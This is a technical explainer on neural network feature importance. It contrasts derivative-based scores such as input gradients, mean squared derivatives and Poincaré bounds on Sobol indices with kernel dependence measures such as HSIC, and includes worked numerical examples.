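# Gradient-based and dependence-based feature importance for neural networks: what each measures and when they disagree

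## Two questions hidden in the word "importance"

A feature importance score is a number that measures how much one input matters to a predictive model. Engineers use these scores to check what a model relies on, and biologists use them to decide which of a thousand genes to test experimentally. The many competing scores for neural networks fall into several families. Gradient-based scores are computed by differentiating a trained network's output with respect to its inputs. Dependence-based scores measure how strongly an input and an output are statistically related, often using kernels, which are functions that score how similar two values are. The best-known kernel method for selecting features is HSIC-Lasso, named after a kernel measure called the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC).

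Importance scores can rank the same inputs differently even when the model and the data stay the same. In *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on a public data set of 731 days of bicycle rentals. The model predicted each day's rentals from 12 features such as temperature, season and wind speed. The researchers then scored the features in two standard ways. One method shuffles a feature's values and records how much worse the predictions become, and the other retrains the model without the feature. The two methods ranked the leading features in different orders.

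The inputs are X = (X_1, …, X_p), here the weather and the calendar, and the target Y is the number of bicycles people actually rented. A network is a function f with adjustable weights. Training sets the weights so that f(X) comes close to Y on past days, and after that f stays fixed. The data distribution P is the joint probability distribution of (X, Y), which describes how often each kind of day occurs and how many bicycles people rent on such days. The function f accepts any input, including a January heatwave that has almost no probability under P. The output f(X) is a different variable from Y, because the network makes errors and because rentals vary for reasons that no feature records.

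### Slope, dependence and rank correlation

The partial derivative of f with respect to X_j is the rate at which the output changes when X_j changes slightly and every other input stays fixed. If the derivative with respect to temperature is 120 on a spring day, raising the temperature by half a degree increases the prediction by about 60 bicycles.

Two variables are independent when knowing one leaves the probabilities of the other unchanged, as with a coin toss and tomorrow's rain, and dependent otherwise. Dependence is broader than correlation, which measures only straight-line relations. If X follows a bell curve centred on zero and Y = X², their correlation is zero even though X completely determines Y.

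Marginal dependence is dependence between one input and the output, ignoring all other inputs. Conditional dependence is the dependence that remains once the other inputs are known. Suppose two thermometers hang outside a window, one accurate and one slightly erratic, and the accurate reading determines whether the heating comes on. The erratic reading is marginally dependent with the heating, but it adds no information once the accurate reading is known. An input can also have conditional dependence without marginal dependence. On a staircase with a light switch at each end, the position of one switch gives no information about whether the light is on if the other switch is equally likely to be up or down, but the two positions together determine whether it is. So neither kind of dependence implies the other. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) prove in *Null importance* that if X_j is independent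 of the other inputs and has no conditional dependence, then it has no marginal dependence either. The converse still fails under this condition, as the staircase example shows.

Rank correlation measures how far two orderings agree. Spearman's version is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones, and it gives every position equal weight. Hahn (2022), in *Interpretability & Explainability of Black-Box Models*, also uses a version based on Savage scores, which gives more weight to the top of the list and so suits readers who care only about the leading inputs. With d features, the feature in rank r receives the score 1/r + 1/(r+1) + … + 1/d, and the Savage correlation is the Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores. For four features, swapping the top two gives a Spearman correlation of 0.8, and so does swapping the bottom two. The Savage correlation is about 0.48 in the first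 case and 0.94 in the second.

### Two questions, and two places to ask them

The question behind gradient-based scores is how the output would change if an input changed slightly. Answering it takes little compute once a network is trained. As Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, one backward pass through the network, the same computation used in training, gives the derivatives for all inputs of an example. The question behind dependence-based scores is how much knowing an input helps predict the output. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) applies this second question to the target, defining importance as the value of X_j for predicting Y under P.

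In *Is Saliency Really Captured By Gradient?*, Yasin, Hare and Marcu (2024) reject treating a large slope as a sign of a large contribution, and report experiments in which gradients did not reliably find the features that mattered to a prediction. There is no mathematical reason to expect that they would. The derivative at a point depends on f alone, as Raskutti and colleagues stress, while dependence is defined only for a given data distribution. The distribution affects a gradient-based measure only if someone averages derivatives over a sample.

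*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives an example on real data where the two kinds of importance differ. The researchers trained a linear model on health survey records from 25,535 people to predict death within five years, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They left out body mass index, so the model's slope with respect to it is exactly zero, and changing it does not change the prediction. Yet body mass index correlates with features the model does use, so knowing it helps an observer guess the prediction. A score that accounts for correlations in the data gave body mass index substantial credit, while one that measures only how the model uses its inputs gave it none.

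Raskutti and colleagues also give conditions under which the same inputs are irrelevant in both senses. They prove that zero slope everywhere that data can fall is equivalent to conditional independence from Y if Y equals f(X) exactly, f is regular enough, and X_j still varies over a continuous range once the other inputs are known. A trained network almost never meets the first condition, since real targets contain noise. The theorem also covers only irrelevant inputs, so the two kinds of measure can still rank relevant inputs in opposite orders.

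The two families can also differ in whether they describe the network or the data, which comparisons between them tend to overlook. An input gradient measures slope in the trained network and uses no labels after training, while HSIC-Lasso run on labels measures dependence in the data and uses no network. Comparing them therefore changes both the measure and the object being measured. The table separates these two differences.

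| | On the network output f(X) | On the target Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Slope** | How fast does the prediction change as X_j moves? *Input gradients; mean squared derivative* | How fast does the average outcome change as X_j moves? *Derivatives of the expected value of Y given X, estimated from data* |
| **Dependence** | How much does knowing X_j help in guessing the prediction? *HSIC between X_j and f(X)* | How much does knowing X_j help in guessing the outcome? *HSIC between X_j and Y; HSIC-Lasso run on labels* |

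The entry for slope on Y refers to the slope of the regression function, the average of Y at each value of X, because a noisy outcome has no derivative. This function is usually unknown and has to be estimated. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, needed no estimate because they used the Lorenz-63 system, a standard three-equation toy model of chaotic weather, and computed reference sensitivities directly from the equations. The network they trained to forecast the system explained 99.99% of the variance in held-out data, but its sensitivities could depart furthest from the true ones where its forecasts were best. Accurate predictions do not guarantee accurate slopes, so the two columns can differ even for an excellent network.

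An input can be important in one cell but not in the other three. In a simulation by Ewald and colleagues, X_2 is a nearly exact copy of X_1, and neither is related to Y. The linear model they fitted contained the term 0.36·X_1 − 0.36·X_2, which gives f(X) a slope of 0.36 in X_1. In the data, the two parts of this term cancel except for a little copying noise. That noise is independent of X_1, so the term creates no dependence between X_1 and f(X). For the target Y, X_1 has neither slope nor dependence. The model still explained 99.7% of the test variance.

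Fairness rules are a more familiar example of the left-hand column. Demographic parity requires a model's decisions to be independent of a protected attribute such as sex, so it concerns the dependence between that attribute and f(X). Raskutti and colleagues contrast it with individual fairness, which holds that similar people should receive similar predictions and which they express through the slope of f with respect to the attribute. If a lender's model doesn't take sex as an input, its slope with respect to sex is zero for every applicant, but it may still violate demographic parity because occupation or first name can carry the same information.

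One experiment in Hahn's thesis compares two diagonally opposite cells of the table. It asks whether pixels that are statistically important in a set of images are also important to a network that classifies them. Hahn measures importance in the data by the dependence between each pixel and the true labels, without using a model. To measure importance to the network, Hahn uses layerwise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backward through the layers and divides it among the pixels, and averages the results over all images. Wang and colleagues note that one common variant of this method is equivalent, up to scaling, to multiplying the gradient by the input. If the two rankings differ, the comparison cannot show whether the network ignored a dependence in the data or whether relevance and dependence are simply different quantities.

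In another chapter of the thesis, Hahn applies one dependence-based method to two networks that learned the same image-classification task by different training procedures and reached similar accuracy. The two pixel rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.907 over all images, but 0.294 over pictures of horses. Sampling noise may account for part of the drop, since a single class has fewer images. But a score computed on the labels alone would have given both networks the same ranking, because their labels were the same.

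### One example or a whole dataset

An instance-level score helps explain one prediction, such as why the network classified a particular image as a zero. A dataset-level score describes the model's behaviour, or the data, as a whole. Gradients are by nature instance-level, since the derivative can differ at every point. HSIC returns one number for a whole sample, which makes it dataset-level. Comparing a gradient heatmap for one photograph with an HSIC ranking would therefore add this as a third difference to the two already in the table.

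A feature's importance for a single input can be misleading if read as its importance in general. Raskutti and colleagues computed gradients for ten handwritten zeros, five that a network classified with the highest confidence and five with the lowest. For the confidently classified zeros, the gradients nearly vanished and the heatmaps were blank. The network still used the pixels, but its output had levelled off near certainty, where small changes to the pixels barely affect it.

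Averaging derivatives over a dataset solves that problem but can introduce another, because positive and negative values can cancel. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026) describes a network that sorts mathematical curves into two classes from a list of coefficients. For each class, it averages the derivatives of the class's score over the curves that the network assigns to that class, regardless of their true labels. The averages for the two classes are nearly equal in size and opposite in sign. Pooling them would give values near zero, even for inputs on which the network plainly depends. The mean squared derivative prevents this cancellation by squaring the derivatives before averaging. From here on, "ranking" means a dataset-level ranking unless the text names a single example.

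### Who wants which answer

Someone auditing a model wants the left-hand column. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a rejected loan applicant needs to know what the bank's model responds to, regardless of what is true about creditworthiness. The researchers trained a model on records from a lending site and moved each applicant's features to the average value, one at a time, in the order given by each of two scores. Both scores were Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the inputs by averaging what each input adds over every possible order of adding them. For a linear model, the version faithful to the model is the slope times the input's distance from its mean. Following it lowered the predicted risk of default far more than following the version faithful to the data. The test somewhat favours the version faithful to the model because it measures success by the change in the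 model's own output, but that is the change that matters to an applicant facing that model.

Someone choosing inputs before training has no f to differentiate, so they need a measure of dependence between the inputs and Y. Whether it should be marginal or conditional depends on the decision. Ewald and colleagues describe a doctor with several biomarkers for a disease. Marginal dependence identifies the biomarkers associated with the disease, and conditional dependence shows whether a particular blood test is still worth taking once the other results are known. They point out that no single score can answer both questions.

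A scientist studying the process that produced the data also wants the right-hand column, but often has only a model to work with. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, distinguish a feature's importance to one fitted model, to a learning algorithm across many training samples, and to the data-generating process itself. Measuring the last requires the best possible predictor, which researchers can only approximate with a strong model. Chen and colleagues tested Shapley values for this purpose, using measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. The Shapley values faithful to the data recovered more of the 40 than those faithful to the model, because they spread credit over correlated genes that the fitted model had dropped.

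None of the four cells shows what would happen if someone intervened in the world. The derivative of f describes the effect of changing a number that enters the network, and dependence describes which values tend to occur together. If a drug acts on a disease only by lowering blood pressure, then the drug and the outcome are independent given blood pressure. A network trained on a dataset that records blood pressure may therefore give the drug a slope of zero, even though the drug made the patients better.

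## What derivative-based scores measure

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each unit multiplies the values from the previous layer by weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies a fixed activation function to the sum. The sum changes with each incoming value at a rate equal to that connection's weight, and the unit's output changes with the sum at a rate equal to the slope of the activation function. Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz (2020), in *NeuralSens*, use the chain rule to multiply these rates along each path from an input to the output and add the results for all paths. Suppose X_1 reaches the output through two hidden units. One path has weights 2 and 3 and an activation slope of 0.5, and the other has weights −1 and 4 and a slope of 0.25. The derivative of f with respect to X_1 is then 2 × 0.5 × 3 + (−1) × 0.25 × 4 = 2.

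Backpropagation does this calculation from the output backwards. It computes the derivatives with respect to one layer's units once and reuses them for every unit in the layer before, so a single backward pass gives the derivative with respect to every input. *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* (Kucherenko and Iooss, 2014) states that computing all the derivatives takes no more computation than four to six evaluations of the function, however many inputs it has. Changing each input slightly, one at a time, would take 1,001 evaluations per data point for a network with 1,000 inputs.

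### From many slopes to one score

A dataset-level score summarises thousands of slopes for each input, one per data point. Pizarroso and colleagues use simulated data with standard normal inputs and Y = X_1² − 0.5·X_2 plus a little noise. A network that learned this formula perfectly would have slope 2·X_1 in X_1 and −0.5 in X_2.

| Summary of the derivative over the data | X_1 | X_2 |
|---|---|---|
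| Mean | 0 | −0.5 |
| Mean absolute value | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Mean squared derivative, ν_j | 4 | 0.25 |
| Standard deviation | 2 | 0 |

The plain mean is zero for X_1, the more influential input, because the output falls as X_1 rises towards zero and increases after that, so the positive and negative derivatives cancel. The same thing happens with electricity demand in Madrid, which the researchers also modelled. Warmer weather reduces demand for heating in winter and increases demand for cooling in summer. Taking absolute values prevents this cancellation, as squaring does.

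ν_j equals the square of the mean plus the square of the standard deviation. The R package NeuralSens reports the mean, the standard deviation and the square root of ν_j, which it labels "mean squared sensitivity". Taking the square root does not change the ranking. The package's developers interpret a non-zero mean with almost no spread as a linear effect, and a large spread as a non-linear one. But a large spread can also come from an interaction. In f = X_1·X_2, the output is linear in X_1 for any fixed X_2, but the slope varies because it equals X_2. Kucherenko and Iooss point out that in the older Morris method, which uses large steps instead of derivatives, a large spread can indicate either curvature or an interaction.

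The mean absolute value and ν_j can also rank inputs differently. An input with slope 1 everywhere scores 1 on both. An input with slope 5 in a tenth of the data and 0 elsewhere has a mean absolute derivative of 0.5 but a ν_j of 2.5. *Splines-Based Feature Importance in Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) uses the mean absolute value, computed on held-out data so that overfitting does not inflate the scores. If someone adds small random errors to X_j, the mean squared change in the output is about ν_j times the variance of those errors. This follows from an approximation in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026).

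All of these scores depend on the units of the inputs. Switching a distance from metres to centimetres multiplies every value by 100. A network that makes the same predictions from the new values has slopes 100 times smaller, so ν_j falls by a factor of 100² = 10,000. Pizarroso and colleagues therefore advise normalising the inputs. This can be done by dividing each input by its standard deviation σ_j before training, and multiplying ν_j by σ_j² afterwards makes the same correction. Either way, the score then depends on how much the input varies in the data as well as on the slope of f.

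Standardising does not help with categories such as a patient's blood type. *From Latent Biomarkers to Clinical Rules* (2026) treats gradients as undefined for categorical inputs. Horel, Mison and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity based Neural Networks Explanations*, argue that derivative scores still apply, because the network receives each category as numbers and handles them as continuous. The derivative exists once a category becomes a column of zeros and ones, but it describes the effect of a small change, such as from 0 to 0.01, which no patient can make. The network's output can also be flat near 0 and near 1 but rise steeply in between, so the difference between f at 1 and f at 0 is a safer measure for such a column.

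### Variants of the gradient

Some popular methods modify the derivative at a single data point before any averaging over the dataset. Their scores differ even for the simple function f(x) = min(x, 1), which rises with slope 1 until x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the raw gradient is 0. Input-times-gradient multiplies the slope by the input's value, so it is also 0. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced integrated gradients, which averages the slope along a straight line from a baseline, such as a black image, to the input and multiplies this average by the difference between the two. With a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 along half the line and 0 along the rest, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1. This equals f(2) − f(0), and with several inputs the scores add up to the corresponding difference, a property called completeness. *SmoothGrad* (2017) averages the gradients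 at many noisy copies of the input. With normal noise of standard deviation 1, about 16% of the copies fall below 1, where the slope is 1, so the score is about 0.16.

Multiplying the gradient by the input removes the effect of the input's scale, but makes the score depend on where the input's zero lies. If a network takes temperature in kelvin instead of Celsius and makes identical predictions, its gradient is the same, but on a 20°C day input-times-gradient multiplies that gradient by 293 instead of 20. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) shows that SmoothGrad does not remove this kind of sensitivity if the method it averages already has it.

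Researchers also pool these variants over datasets. *Vision-based Deep Learning Analysis of Unordered Biomedical Tabular Datasets* (2026) combines the magnitudes of integrated gradients within each class into one importance profile. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) compares gene rankings from networks trained with different random seeds. In one of its experiments, a gene's percentile rank (scaled from 0 to 1) under integrated gradients typically had a standard deviation of 0.09 to 0.11 across seeds, compared with 0.278 for unrelated rankings. DeepSHAP, an approximation to Shapley values, was less stable, at 0.12 to 0.16. A shift of ten percentile points hardly affects which genes are near the top, but it makes the exact order of neighbouring genes unreliable.

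*AGOP-IxG* (2026) uses gradients from the whole training set to improve scores for single examples. It multiplies each pair of partial derivatives and averages the products over the training data. This gives a matrix whose diagonal contains the mean squared derivatives and whose other entries show which derivatives tend to be large together. The method multiplies an example's gradient by the leading part of this matrix, which filters out directions in which the network rarely responds, and uses the result in place of the raw gradient in input-times-gradient.

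### The total Sobol index and the Poincaré bound

A slope does not show how much an input moves the output over the range of values it actually takes. The total Sobol index measures this for independent inputs. Hold every input except X_j fixed, and let X_j vary. Average the resulting variance of the output over the values of the other inputs, and divide by the output's overall variance:

S_j^tot = E[Var(f(X) | all inputs except X_j)] / Var f(X)

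*Gradient-based Active Learning with Gaussian Processes for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) gives an equivalent form of the index as 1 minus the share of the output's variance that the other inputs explain without X_j. For f = X_1 + X_2·X_3 with independent standard normal inputs, the output's variance is 2 and each input has an index of 0.5. The indices add up to 1.5 because the variance of the product counts towards both X_2 and X_3.

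The mean squared derivative gives an upper bound on this index. Sobol' and Kucherenko proved this for uniform and normal inputs, and *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures* (Lamboni, Iooss and colleagues, 2012) extended the result to a large class of continuous distributions.

1. Fix the other inputs, so that only X_j varies along a line. Subtract from f its average along that line, and call the remainder u. On every such line u has mean zero, and the mean of u² is the variance in the definition above. Over all lines together, E[u²] = S_j^tot · Var f.
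2. The average that was subtracted does not depend on X_j, so u and f have the same derivative with respect to X_j.
3. A Poincaré inequality limits how large a function can be when its slope is small. If g(X_j) has mean zero, then E[g²] ≤ C·E[(g′)²], where C depends only on the distribution of X_j. Intuitively, a function cannot get far from its own average without being steep somewhere.
4. Apply this inequality to u on each line, and average over the lines. Because the inputs are independent, X_j has the same distribution on every line, so the same C applies. The result is S_j^tot · Var f ≤ C·ν_j, or S_j^tot ≤ C·ν_j / Var f.

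For an input distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, C = 1/π² (about 0.101). For a normal input, C = σ_j². Kucherenko and Iooss note that neither constant can be smaller. With a uniform input, the upper bound equals the true index for f = cos(πx) and is about 1.22 times the true index for a straight line. Kucherenko and Iooss also give a version of the bound that gives more weight to slopes in the middle of the range and is exact for straight lines. *On one dimensional weighted Poincare inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2024) generalises such weighting to other distributions.

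The ceiling does not depend on units, since multiplying an input by c multiplies C by c² and divides ν_j by c². Standardising the inputs only partly substitutes for using C. C is about 1.2 times the variance for a uniform input and 4 times for an exponential one, so two standardised inputs with equal ν_j can have different ceilings.

The bound can only show that an input contributes little variance. If C·ν_j / Var f is 0.01, X_j accounts for at most 1% of the output's variance, whatever the shape of f. A large value doesn't show that X_j contributes much, because a function can be steep and still stay close to its average. Kucherenko and Iooss report a bound of 3.83 for an input whose index is 0.79, although no index can exceed 1. In a 20-input test by Lamboni and colleagues, the input with by far the largest ν_j had a bound of 7.98 but an index of only 0.165, lower than those of two other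 inputs.

The mean derivative, without squaring, can supply some of the missing information. Kucherenko and Song (2016), in *Derivative-based Global Sensitivity Measures and Their Link with Sobol' Sensitivity Indices*, prove that for a normal input the index is at least σ_j² times the squared mean derivative, divided by Var f. Since ν_j is the squared mean plus the squared standard deviation, the gap between the lower and upper bounds depends entirely on how much the slope varies. For X_2 in the table above, the slope is constant, so the bounds coincide and give the exact index, 0.11. For X_1, whose true index is 0.89, the bounds are 0 and 1.78, which are uninformative because the index always lies between 0 and 1.

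The proof assumes that the inputs are independent and that the function has no jumps. If the inputs are dependent, some of the lines in step 1 pass through combinations that never occur in the data. Networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative sums and the sum itself otherwise, have kinks but no jumps, so the bound still holds. A step function has zero slope almost everywhere, so its ν_j is zero even if the step is huge. ν_j is also estimated from a sample, and in one test by Kucherenko and Iooss the estimated ceilings could fall below the true indices with fewer than 30 points. *Global Activity Scores* (2025) replaces derivatives with differences over larger steps and finds this more robust when the function is noisy.

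### Scores and significance tests for networks

Horel and colleagues scored each input to a neural network by the square root of its mean squared derivative, rescaled so that the scores add up to 100. They tested this on simulated data with Y = cos(X_1) + sin(X_2) + 2·X_3 + X_4 + 0.01·X_5 plus noise, where all inputs are standard normal. X_3 scored twice as high as X_4, in line with their coefficients. The researchers also judged the effects of X_1 and X_2 to be roughly equal. The slopes of cos(X_1) and sin(X_2) are similar in size, but sin(X_2) contributes more than twice as much variance to the output (0.43 against 0.20).

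They then trained a network on 25,000 credit-card records with 23 inputs to predict defaults, and kept another 5,000 records for testing. Scoring the inputs took half a second, against six hours for LIME, which fits a simple linear model around each prediction. Four of the top five inputs were the same under both methods, but this is weak support for either, since LIME's linear models also measure local slopes. Retraining gives better evidence. A smaller network that used only the roughly ten inputs that made up 90% of the total score had a test error of 18.5%, compared with 18.7% for the full network, so the discarded inputs were not needed.

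A trained network almost never has a slope of exactly zero, even for an irrelevant input. In *Significance Tests for Neural Networks*, Horel and Giesecke (2019) therefore test whether ν_j is larger than chance would produce. The null hypothesis is that the true regression function has a mean squared derivative of zero with respect to X_j, and the test statistic is ν_j for the fitted network. They prove that under the null hypothesis, ν_j times a factor that grows with the sample size approaches a known distribution, a mixture of chi-square distributions built from weighted squares of normal variables. If the scaled ν_j exceeds that distribution's 95th percentile, the researcher rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level. The proof covers only networks with a single hidden layer of sigmoid units.

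In their simulation, eight independent inputs were uniform between −1 and 1. The target was X_1² + X_2X_3 + cos(X_4) + exp(X_5X_6) + 0.1X_7, plus a constant and a little noise, so X_8 had no effect. Over 250 simulated data sets, the test detected all seven relevant inputs every time, while a standard test in a linear model reliably detected only X_7. A 5% test should flag X_8 in about 5% of data sets, but this one flagged it in 35% with one method of computing the limiting distribution and never with another. When some of the inputs were correlated, the second method flagged X_8 in 0.4% of data sets and still detected all the others.

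Horel and Giesecke also propose ranking inputs by the statistic, which puts X_1 first at 1.31, ahead of X_5 and X_6 at 0.48. But leaving out X_1 and retraining increased the squared error by only 0.089, less than leaving out X_2, X_3, X_5 or X_6. For independent inputs and an accurate network, this increase is close to the numerator of the total Sobol index, so X_1 ranks only fifth by its share of the variance.

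Significance is also easy to reach in a large data set. In the test on 76,247 house sales in Merced County, California, 64 of 68 inputs were significant. The ranking by ν_j was more informative. The last sale price came first, followed by land area and month of sale, while house size came tenth. Newer tests extend to deeper networks but use other quantities. *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification* (2026) covers deep ReLU networks and measures how predictions change when inputs are modified. *Minimal Sufficient Representations for Self-interpretable Deep Neural Networks* (2026) tests weighted combinations of inputs that the network has learned.

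All these methods describe the data only as well as the network's slopes do. The NeuralSens paper argues that all sufficiently accurate networks will have the same derivatives, whatever their structure. The Lorenz-63 network is a counterexample because it forecasts accurately despite having inaccurate slopes.

### Inputs that matter only in a small region

Pizarroso, Alfaya and colleagues (2023), in *Metric Tools for Sensitivity Analysis with Applications to Neural Networks*, argue that averages can hide an input that matters only in rare situations. For example, an input with slope 3 in 1% of the data and slope 0 elsewhere has a ν_j of 0.09, while an input with slope 1 everywhere has a ν_j of 1. Their alternative, the α-curve, raises the absolute slopes to a power α, averages them, and takes the α-th root. At α = 1 this is the mean absolute derivative, at α = 2 it is the square root of ν_j,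 and as α grows it approaches the largest absolute slope in the data. For the rare input, these values are 0.03, 0.3 and 3, and the curve exceeds the steady input's value of 1 once α is above about 4.2. They advise against removing an input unless its α-curve is low at every α.

On California house prices, longitude had a higher average slope than latitude, but latitude had the highest slope at any single point. The researchers suggest that a small move north or south may cross between neighbourhoods with very different prices. An auditor looking for rare but serious errors has good reason to check the largest slopes, because a low ν_j limits only an input's share of the total variance. However, the largest slope comes from a single data point, so one irregularity in the fitted network can determine it.

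Their main simulated example is less convincing. The output is X_1² + 2·X_2 plus a tenth of the cube root of X_3, and all inputs are standard normal. Averages over 50,000 points make X_3 look almost irrelevant, while the α-curve shows very steep slopes near zero. But the output is steeper in X_3 than in X_2 only when X_3 is within about 0.002 of zero, and crossing that entire interval changes the output by about 0.026, compared with an output standard deviation of about 2.4. X_3 contributes roughly 0.1% of the variance, so the low average correctly reflects its small influence, though partly by luck. The squared slope of a cube root grows so fast near zero that its true mean is infinite, and the sample average would keep rising as more points landed close to zero.

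## How HSIC measures dependence with kernels

The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) needs only paired values, such as the temperature and the number of bicycle rentals on each of 731 days, whereas derivative-based scores need a function to differentiate. Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues introduced HSIC as a general measure of dependence in *Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms* (2005). It is based on the idea that if two variables are related, examples that are alike in one tend to be alike in the other. If rentals depend on temperature, two days with similar temperatures should usually have more similar rentals than two days picked at random.

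### From similarities to a score

A kernel k(x, x′) gives a similarity score to two values. The usual choice for numbers is the Gaussian kernel:

k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / 2σ²)

The Gaussian kernel k(x, x′) equals 1 when the two values are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width σ sets the scale. At a distance of σ the similarity is 0.61, and at 3σ it is 0.01. A similarity score is a kernel only if each value x can be represented by a vector φ(x), possibly with infinitely many coordinates, such that k(x, x′) is the inner product of φ(x) and φ(x′) (Schrab, 2025, *A Practical Introduction to Kernel Discrepancies*).

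Applying k to every pair of examples' values of X_j gives an n × n table of similarities, the Gram matrix K. A second kernel l, applied to the outputs, gives a second Gram matrix L. Multiplying matching entries of K and L and adding the products would give a large total even for unrelated variables, because Gaussian similarities are always positive. Centring corrects for this by subtracting from each entry the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then adding back the mean of the whole matrix. A positive centred entry means that two examples are more alike than expected from how similar each is to the rest of the data.

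The standard estimate of HSIC is the average product of matching centred entries:

HSIC = (1/n²) · tr(KHLH), with H = I − (1/n)·11ᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, 1 is a column of ones, and tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Multiplying K by H on both sides centres it, and the trace adds up the products. Some papers leave out the factor 1/n², but this doesn't change the ranking of inputs.

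### A worked example

Let X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let Y = X². Their covariance, E[X³] − E[X]·E[X²], is zero, as in the earlier bell-curve example. The table gives the Gram matrices for Gaussian kernels of width 1, with columns in the same order as rows.

| | K (similarity in X) | L (similarity in Y) | K centred | L centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = −1 | 1, 0.607, 0.135 | 1, 0.607, 1 | 0.472, −0.079, −0.393 | 0.087, −0.175, 0.087 |
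| X = 0 | 0.607, 1, 0.607 | 0.607, 1, 0.607 | −0.079, 0.158, −0.079 | −0.175, 0.350, −0.175 |
| X = 1 | 0.135, 0.607, 1 | 1, 0.607, 1 | −0.393, −0.079, 0.472 | 0.087, −0.175, 0.087 |

The nine products of matching centred entries sum to 0.124, and dividing by 9 gives an HSIC of 0.0138. The pair X = −1 and X = 1 lowers the total because the two rows are far apart in X but identical in Y. The other entries outweigh it because the row with X = 0 differs from the other two in both X and Y. The three rows represent the whole distribution, so 0.0138 is the true HSIC, not a sample estimate.

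### Why zero means independence

Let (X′, Y′) be a second example drawn independently of (X, Y), and let Y″ be the output of a third. As the sample grows, the estimate approaches

HSIC(X, Y) = E[k(X, X′)·l(Y, Y′)] + E[k(X, X′)]·E[l(Y, Y′)] − 2·E[k(X, X′)·l(Y, Y″)]

If X and Y are independent, the first and last expectations both split into the product E[k(X, X′)]·E[l(Y, Y′)]. The formula then adds this product twice and subtracts it twice, so HSIC is zero.

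Whether a zero also implies independence depends on the kernels. Each kernel comes with a set of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space. For the Gaussian kernel, this set contains weighted sums of bell-shaped bumps with different centres, and the limits of such sums. Da Veiga (2013), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis with Dependence Measures*, defines the cross-covariance operator C by the covariances between functions from the two sets. For every function g of X and every function h of Y,

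⟨g, C h⟩ = E[g(X)·h(Y)] − E[g(X)]·E[h(Y)]

HSIC is the squared Hilbert-Schmidt norm of C, which extends the sum of squared entries of a covariance matrix to infinitely many functions. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) gives an equivalent form, the sum of the squared singular values of C. The largest singular value is the greatest covariance between any pair of unit-length functions, and each later one is the greatest covariance between a pair orthogonal to the earlier pairs.

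So HSIC is zero only if no function in the first set covaries with any function in the second. With Gaussian kernels, the functions in each set can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range. If X and Y are dependent, some event involving X and some event involving Y occur together more or less often than they would by chance. Functions in the two sets can approximate the indicators of these events (1 if the event occurs, 0 otherwise), so at least one pair of functions has a nonzero covariance. In the example above, a bump centred on X = 0 and a bump centred on Y = 0 both take the values 0.607, 1 and 0.607 at the three points, which gives a covariance of 0.034.

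A weaker condition, that both kernels are characteristic, is enough for HSIC to be a valid measure of independence between two variables (Cribeiro-Ramallo, Kalinke and Szabó, 2026, *Minimax Lower Bounds of Kernel Discrepancy Estimation*). A kernel is characteristic if the average of φ(x) over a distribution uniquely identifies that distribution. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, and so is the Laplace kernel, which uses the distance instead of its square.

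### Linear kernels give the squared correlation

The linear kernel k(x, x′) = x·x′ is not characteristic. Its set contains only multiples of x, so HSIC can detect only the covariance between X and Y themselves. The centred entries are (x_i − x̄)(x_j − x̄) for the input and (y_i − ȳ)(y_j − ȳ) for the output, and the double sum splits into two identical factors:

(1/n²) Σ_i Σ_j (x_i − x̄)(x_j − x̄)(y_i − ȳ)(y_j − ȳ) = [(1/n) Σ_i (x_i − x̄)(y_i − ȳ)]² = Cov(X, Y)²

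On standardised variables, HSIC with linear kernels is therefore the squared correlation. Correlations of 0.6 and −0.6 both give 0.36. For Y = X² in the example, HSIC with linear kernels is zero. With several inputs and outputs, it is the sum of the squared covariances between each input and each output, which *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) writes as the squared norm of the cross-covariance matrix.

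*Supervised Feature Selection via Dependence Estimation* (Song, Smola and colleagues, 2007) treats the choice of kernel as a way to express prior knowledge. A linear kernel suits someone who expects straight-line relations, but it may give a score near zero to an input with a purely U-shaped effect, such as temperature in a model of electricity demand.

### Normalised HSIC and distance correlation

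The value 0.0138 is hard to interpret because the largest possible HSIC depends on the kernels and on how the variables are distributed. Normalised HSIC divides by the dependence of each variable on itself:

HSIC(X, Y) / √(HSIC(X, X) · HSIC(Y, Y))

Normalised HSIC lies between 0 and 1. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) calls it centred kernel alignment, describes it as the cosine of the angle between the two centred Gram matrices, and uses it to compare the internal representations of neural networks. Da Veiga uses its square root as an importance score and calls this score the kernel-based distance correlation. In the X² example, HSIC(X, X) is 0.0893 and HSIC(Y, Y) is 0.0306, so normalised HSIC is 0.264 and its square root is 0.51.

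The name comes from distance correlation, which uses distances between examples instead of similarities. Da Veiga cites a proof that distance correlation and HSIC are the same measure with different kernels. With the kernel ½(|z| + |z′| − |z − z′|), four times HSIC equals the squared distance covariance. The distance correlation between X and X² is 0.56, close to the result with the Gaussian kernel. Distance correlation has no kernel width to choose, and changing an input's units does not affect it because distances scale with the data.

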